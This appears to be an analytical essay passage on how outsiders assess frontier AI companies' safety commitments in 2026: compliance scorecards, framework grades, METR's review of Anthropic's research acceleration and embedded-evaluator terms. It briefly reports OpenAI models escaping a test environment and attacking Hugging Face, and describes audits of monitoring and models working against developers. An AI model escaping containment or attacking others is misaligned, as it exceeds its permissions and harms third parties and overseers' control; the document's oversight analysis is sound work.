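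When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by not releasing another top model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in early November. OpenAI's decision may have influenced Anthropic's later training delay, though Anthropic had its own evidence about how fast its research was moving.

OpenAI has since tried to make a joint slowdown easier to agree on. It published measurements of how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, which gives competitors a clearer view of its progress. It also proposed the measure as a basis for common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes the company's hope that this would further the White House Accords, under which AI developers agreed to establish safety standards. He welcomes the disclosure but points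 out that the measure excludes everything a model learns in later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

OpenAI didn't invoke the framework's exception for dangerous releases by rivals in its August and September statements on Astra. The company may have concluded that no rival's model met the conditions, or it may not have wanted to lower its safeguards so soon after its own models had attacked another company.

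## What scorecards and outside assessors have been able to establish

Nearly everything outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies' own statements. Researchers and campaigners have tried to learn more by scoring many companies against the same list and by working inside a company for weeks or months.

### What a score on the White House commitments means

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for all sixteen companies that had signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

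The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. The researchers asked whether a company has security practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each got two of the three points, or 66.7%. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Eleven companies got zero, and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and nobody above 66.7%, the average can't be higher than 21%.)

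A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company with excellent security might keep the details quiet to avoid helping thieves. Some of the sixteen also build few models, so they have little to protect.

High scores can also mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio. Fourteen companies scored 100%, many of them because they don't make image or audio models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

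The question closest to a company's strategic decisions was whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did, partly because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process. OpenAI did not earn this point but still ranked first overall, because the question counts no more than whether a company reports what its models can do. All sixteen companies report that, and they would presumably do so anyway to sell the models.

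Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so many of these questions must have been hard to judge. The whole team then discussed the disagreements. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single answer.

The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, months before the first companies signed, so a company could get credit for what it was already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. That would be the same self-selection that complicated research on the chemical industry.

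### Grading the text of a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study by Stelling and colleagues that documented the disappearance of xAI's thresholds, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The figures differ between versions of the study. In the first version, from December 2025, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

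The 52% is probably the more useful number. It shows that the weaker companies could improve a great deal by adopting passages their competitors have already written. But even the industry's best ideas combined would earn only about half the marks. Either the criteria include things that don't suit AI, or AI developers have yet to write down much of what other dangerous industries expect.

These scores measure what the documents contain. A company could move from 20% to 52% by copying its competitors' best passages, without hiring anyone or delaying anything, while a company with careful staff but a short, vague framework would score badly. Still, a written promise gives staff something to cite when they need cooperation, as Holden Karnofsky thinks happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

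### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Besides documents, the evidence included test results, safety incidents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

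| Company | White House score, evidence to December 2024 | Index grade, evidence to June 2026 | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- |
| xAI | Not scored | F | D |
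| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | F | F |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its February change.

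The overall grades barely reflect this. Anthropic got a C+ in the winter edition, then dropped its pledge to pause, and got a C+ again in the summer edition. A pledge to pause affects only a few of the 37 indicators, and Anthropic did well on others, such as publishing how its models should behave. Anyone who looked only at the grade would have missed the most disputed change to any company's commitments that year.

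Some of the marks depend little on a company's own choices. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which measures its opinions more than its safety practice.

The institute also concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. It reached this conclusion by comparing reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The comparison supports a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it doesn't show whether the companies kept the specific promises in their frameworks.

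### Did the scores predict what companies did?

The two companies with the best grades in July, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the two with well-documented decisions to hold back models or training in 2026. If the nine companies had been ranked at random, those two would have had a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. The match is less impressive than it looks because they also have some of the most capable models, and so more occasions to hold something back. Anthropic also decided to withhold Mythos Preview before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the grade couldn't have predicted that decision.

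In July, the panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers. But that same month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A company that is good at measuring what its models can do may still fail to contain them during testing.

The panel's written advice was more informative than its grade. The panel advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use instead of afterwards. The July incident came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so the panel had identified roughly the right weakness.

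High scores didn't prevent disputes either. OpenAI and Google ranked first and third on the White House commitments, and both faced accusations in February 2026 of departing from their frameworks. But a company that publishes more gives its critics more to check, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty. Mistral AI hasn't published a framework, so critics can't accuse it of breaking one. A simple count of broken promises would therefore favor the least open companies.

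For a fairer test, the panel could name a promise that each company is likely to have to act on within a year and give the probability that the company will keep it. After a few editions, readers could see whether companies with better grades kept more of their expensive promises.

### What an outsider found in Anthropic's private report

Companies had begun to show outsiders more before any outsiders worked in their offices. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the danger that AI agents used inside a company might act against it. The companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except in cases that METR identified in it.

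Outside review can also change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR then carried out a longer investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had access to training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

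The investigation also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which nobody could have found from public documents alone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

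The difference matters because a doubling of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that level, when the private report showed that it could already be there. Anthropic's public wording was defensible because the company thought the estimate was probably too high, but it was the more reassuring way to describe an uncertain result.

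METR could publish its conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

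This is a better reason for secrecy than most, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the public must still rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Outsiders can't do much to check that reading.

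### Who may see what

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing this with a team from METR, separately from the investigation that ended that month. OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

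Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms at Anthropic. The clearest accounts of the terms at OpenAI come from two of the assessors. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's at length.

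| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with desks and company computers | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
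| Limits on access | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

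METR has much broader access at Anthropic than Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

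Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a manager skipped a test to meet a launch date. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it can also keep unrecorded facts out of the report, and these are often the most revealing facts about a decision.

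OpenAI's board will learn more from Transluce than the public will. Transluce will give the board's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, and can take disagreements about access directly to the committee. This could matter more than a public report, because the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. It also partly fixes a weakness in OpenAI's procedure, which otherwise leaves directors dependent on what the company's staff tell them.

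Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these arrangements give OpenAI too much control for the assessments to count as independent. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article's complaints about access largely match the assessors' descriptions. OpenAI chose the assessors and sets different terms for each. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and some of them have much less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

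Money could also make an assessor less independent. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for its pilot beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture may do good technical work, but it will have an unusually large interest in staying on good terms with the company it evaluates.

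Access is also of little use without enough time to examine the evidence. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days in total at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports often missed important details or were wrong. Apollo's four months should let people read more of the evidence themselves.

### Whether assessors examine decisions or only models

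OpenAI's four assessors will mostly study models and the systems that monitor them. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help find and fix unwanted behaviour during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

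This work avoids one of Michael Power's main complaints about auditors, because the assessors will test OpenAI's models instead of only checking that the company followed a procedure. It could also reveal means-ends decoupling, for instance if Transluce finds that the company's tests for deception don't detect it. But none of these assignments covers whether OpenAI would have released a model on a different date without its Preparedness Framework. Transluce comes closest because it has access to safety case documents, and OpenAI paused training in September when an assumption in its safety case failed.

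Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role, in which embedded evaluators could follow the company's decisions about how it builds and deploys models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. METR can also publish findings about the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. METR's remit therefore seems to include release decisions, although it can only observe and report on them. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

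Launch plans, dated memos, budget requests and exception logs would best show whether a framework changed a decision. OpenAI hasn't announced that any of its assessors may see them. METR may be able to see many of them at Anthropic, if the company's own risk assessors can. But legally privileged material is off limits, and executives are likely to ask for a lawyer's advice on a memo about whether to launch a dangerous model. Customer data is also off limits, which makes it harder to find out whether safeguards stop real people who want to cause harm.

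A court might obtain some of the records that outside assessors can't. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes far enough, the state could demand emails and launch plans from the weeks around particular decisions, although OpenAI could withhold privileged legal advice and ask the court to keep other documents secret.
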